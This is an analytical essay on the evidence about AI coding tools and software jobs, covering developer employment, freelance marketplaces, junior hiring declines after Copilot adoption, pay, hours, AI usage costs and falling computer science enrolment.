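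American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7% fewer than at their peak in November 2022 and a smaller decline than fears of replacement would suggest. Online marketplaces for freelance work have done worse. Fiverr's active buyers fell 21.9% in a year and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5%, and its management blamed AI for part of the decline. Upwork's active clients fell 4.1%. Both companies' shares have dropped relative to the market, but much of that fall came before coding agents, and both sites sell many services besides programming.

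Investors can react faster than customers. Bessen mentions a viral essay by Matt Shumer that described AI as a general substitute for mental work and unsettled financial markets. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, made an earlier and more careful measurement by tracking technology companies' shares for 10 to 30 days after GitHub Copilot went on general sale in June 2022. The gains went mainly to companies that spent relatively little on research and had many senior developers. These share prices reflect what investors expected of an autocomplete tool, so they are weak evidence of software companies' prospects now that their customers have agents.

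### Developer postings and young workers' jobs

Advertised jobs have fallen much further than employment. Malo and colleagues report that Indeed's index of job postings for software developers dropped from 233.9 in February 2022 to 142.5 when ChatGPT came out that November, and to 78.3 by October 2026. Almost 60% of the fall came before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Postings have risen 16% since January 2025, while agents were spreading.

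The most widely discussed evidence of harm concerns young workers in general. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and followed employment in each.

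Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose about 10% in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The fall happened because firms hired fewer young workers, while departures did not rise. It was steepest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and the researchers found no such pattern where people mostly use it as an aid.

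An earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a 16% decline, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to each firm. Measured consistently, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Critics have offered several other explanations, including higher interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), replied that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects how rates affect the production of goods, so it may miss the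 effect on office work.

Education is a more serious problem. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. They note that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models do well at what students learn from textbooks. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also larger in the ADP payroll data (13.2 points) than in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey (2.2 points).

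Most such studies, as The Argument points out, rely on measures of what AI could do in a job rather than how people actually use it. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reviewed the research and judged the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without technology firms and computer occupations to show that a slump in technology hiring doesn't drive their result, and the gap remained. This check supports the claim well for young workers across the economy, but because it leaves out programmers, it can't be used to estimate how much of the fall in hiring of young programmers is due to AI.

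### AI, interest rates and over-hiring

Raymond and Dillon (2026) come closer to answering that in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 companies in Europe and the Americas that together employ 38% of American programmers. All already stored their code on GitHub when its owner, Microsoft, began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023.

These companies already had regular contract reviews with GitHub, scheduled before Copilot went on sale. The reviews brought together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve a new tool. Companies with an early review therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to how fast they were growing. A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting for its review.

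Companies that had reached their review hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than those that had not. The review led only a minority of them to adopt Copilot, so Raymond and Dillon scale up the difference, as Cui and colleagues did in their trial. They estimate that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at companies that adopted it because of the review, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced ones held steady, but companies became choosier, and the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into jobs that consist largely of coding. The estimates imply that adoption cuts this to 52%.

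Two checks support the design. Contract reviews that took place before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of other professionals, such as accountants. Dillon works for Microsoft, which has little to gain from a finding that its product reduces junior hiring.

Raymond and Dillon also conclude that shocks other than AI account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Hiring began to fall in March 2022, after an unusual surge in 2021 and ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. At companies that never adopted the tool, the monthly hiring rate still dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. The data don't show how much of the non-AI decline came from interest rates, the correction of earlier over-hiring or a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from immediately deducting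 software development costs.

Their data help explain why other studies disagree. Companies that went on to buy Copilot had hired heavily in 2021. A simple comparison before and after adoption seems to show that the tool lowered hiring by 5.1% and raised technical headcount by 1.8%. Researchers would therefore call AI bad or good for jobs depending on whether they looked only at hiring or only at headcount.

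Copilot had no detectable effect on departures, or on technical headcount in the first year. The average workforce is more than 8,000, but only about one employee in eight is technical. If the shortfall of sixteen hires a quarter lasted a full year and people left at the usual rate, the technical staff would end up about 6% smaller than otherwise. That is compatible with the results of Chen and Stratton, who detected no change in the number of engineers at companies with agents but could not rule out a fall of that size.

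Total developer employment can still grow, as in Bessen's count, while these companies hire fewer beginners. Some of the people they turn away may find work at smaller firms or in other technical jobs. The data end in June 2025, so they cover tools that completed code and answered questions. Nobody seems to have studied the agents of 2026 with as careful a design.

### Pay, hours and the AI bill

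Payroll data show little sign that developers are earning more as they produce more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small differences in base pay between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. After ChatGPT's release, average pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the gap later narrowed. This may only mean that employers stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would lift the average without anyone getting a raise. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income.

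Some developers are working longer. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a University of California, Berkeley, study of one technology company, where employees took on more tasks and worked more hours after adopting AI, though nobody had ordered them to use it. The article also cites data on more than 500 developers from Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking engineering work. They merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. The rise in out-of-hours commits is limited evidence of overwork, because it would also occur if developers did about a fifth more of everything at the same times of day. Multitudes' interviews, in which developers described pressure to deliver more, are better evidence.

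Junior developers used to show their ability by writing good code, but employers now can't easily tell whether the junior or an AI wrote it. Ye compared developers on public companies' open-source projects by how well AI handles the programming languages they use. After Copilot's launch, senior developers whose languages AI handles best wrote more code. Juniors using those languages turned to more original projects instead, and became more likely to change employers. Among the juniors who moved, the more inventive ones tended to win promotions, while those who mainly wrote code tended to take lower positions. So some employers may be hiring fewer juniors not only because agents do their work, but also because juniors' ability has become harder to judge.

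Learning on the job may suffer too. In an Anthropic experiment that Scientific American describes, engineers who used AI while working with an unfamiliar code library were not significantly faster, and scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library. The biggest gap was in debugging, which is much of the work of supervising an agent. Willison had predicted that mid-career engineers would be in the most trouble, but by November 2026 he was no longer sure and thought juniors might be.

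AI companies take part of the gain as usage fees. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a developer's AI costs $100 to $250 a month with moderate use and $500 to $2,000 with heavy use of agents. If a developer costs the employer $200,000 a year, heavy use adds between 3% and 12%. StrongDM's benchmark of $1,000 a day would more than double the cost of that developer. The price of running a model has fallen sharply, but a team of agents working in parallel uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session, so total spending may not fall. The employer also pays for the time people spend writing specifications, checking suggestions and repairing faults.

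At the lower end of that range, fees replace only a small share of wages. They matter more if AI does most of the labour, as it did in the rewrites of Bun and the Copilot runtime, because the AI bill can exceed the programmers' pay. Lower software prices would then depend mainly on competition among AI companies.

### Effects so far and expectations

Students have already reacted. In fall 2025, enrolment in computer and information science fell at every level, including a 14% drop in graduate programmes, while total enrolment grew 1%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges. The decline sped up in fall 2026, when undergraduate enrolment in the subject fell by more than 12%, according to Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported that October. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell 18% and graduate enrolment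 fell 27%. Some students seem to have moved to data science or data analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by fall 2025, according to the Clearinghouse.

These numbers measure what students believe about jobs several years away, so they can't confirm that the jobs will be gone. Students who read the same headlines about layoffs can all make the same mistake. If companies also keep hiring fewer beginners, there could be a shortage of experienced engineers in the 2030s.

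The best-established effect of AI on software work is the fall in junior hiring at large companies that adopted Copilot. Companies also face AI usage bills, and some have chosen to build a tool instead of buying one. A collapse in software prices and a large loss of developer jobs are so far only predictions. So is a boom in which cheap software creates far more work for programmers, because the growth in Bessen's numbers continues a trend that began long before AI. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) focus on software because AI's abilities are furthest along in that profession. The evidence from 2026 supports their claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers. Whether it will depends on how much of the remaining work agents take over, and on how much software people still want when it is cheap.
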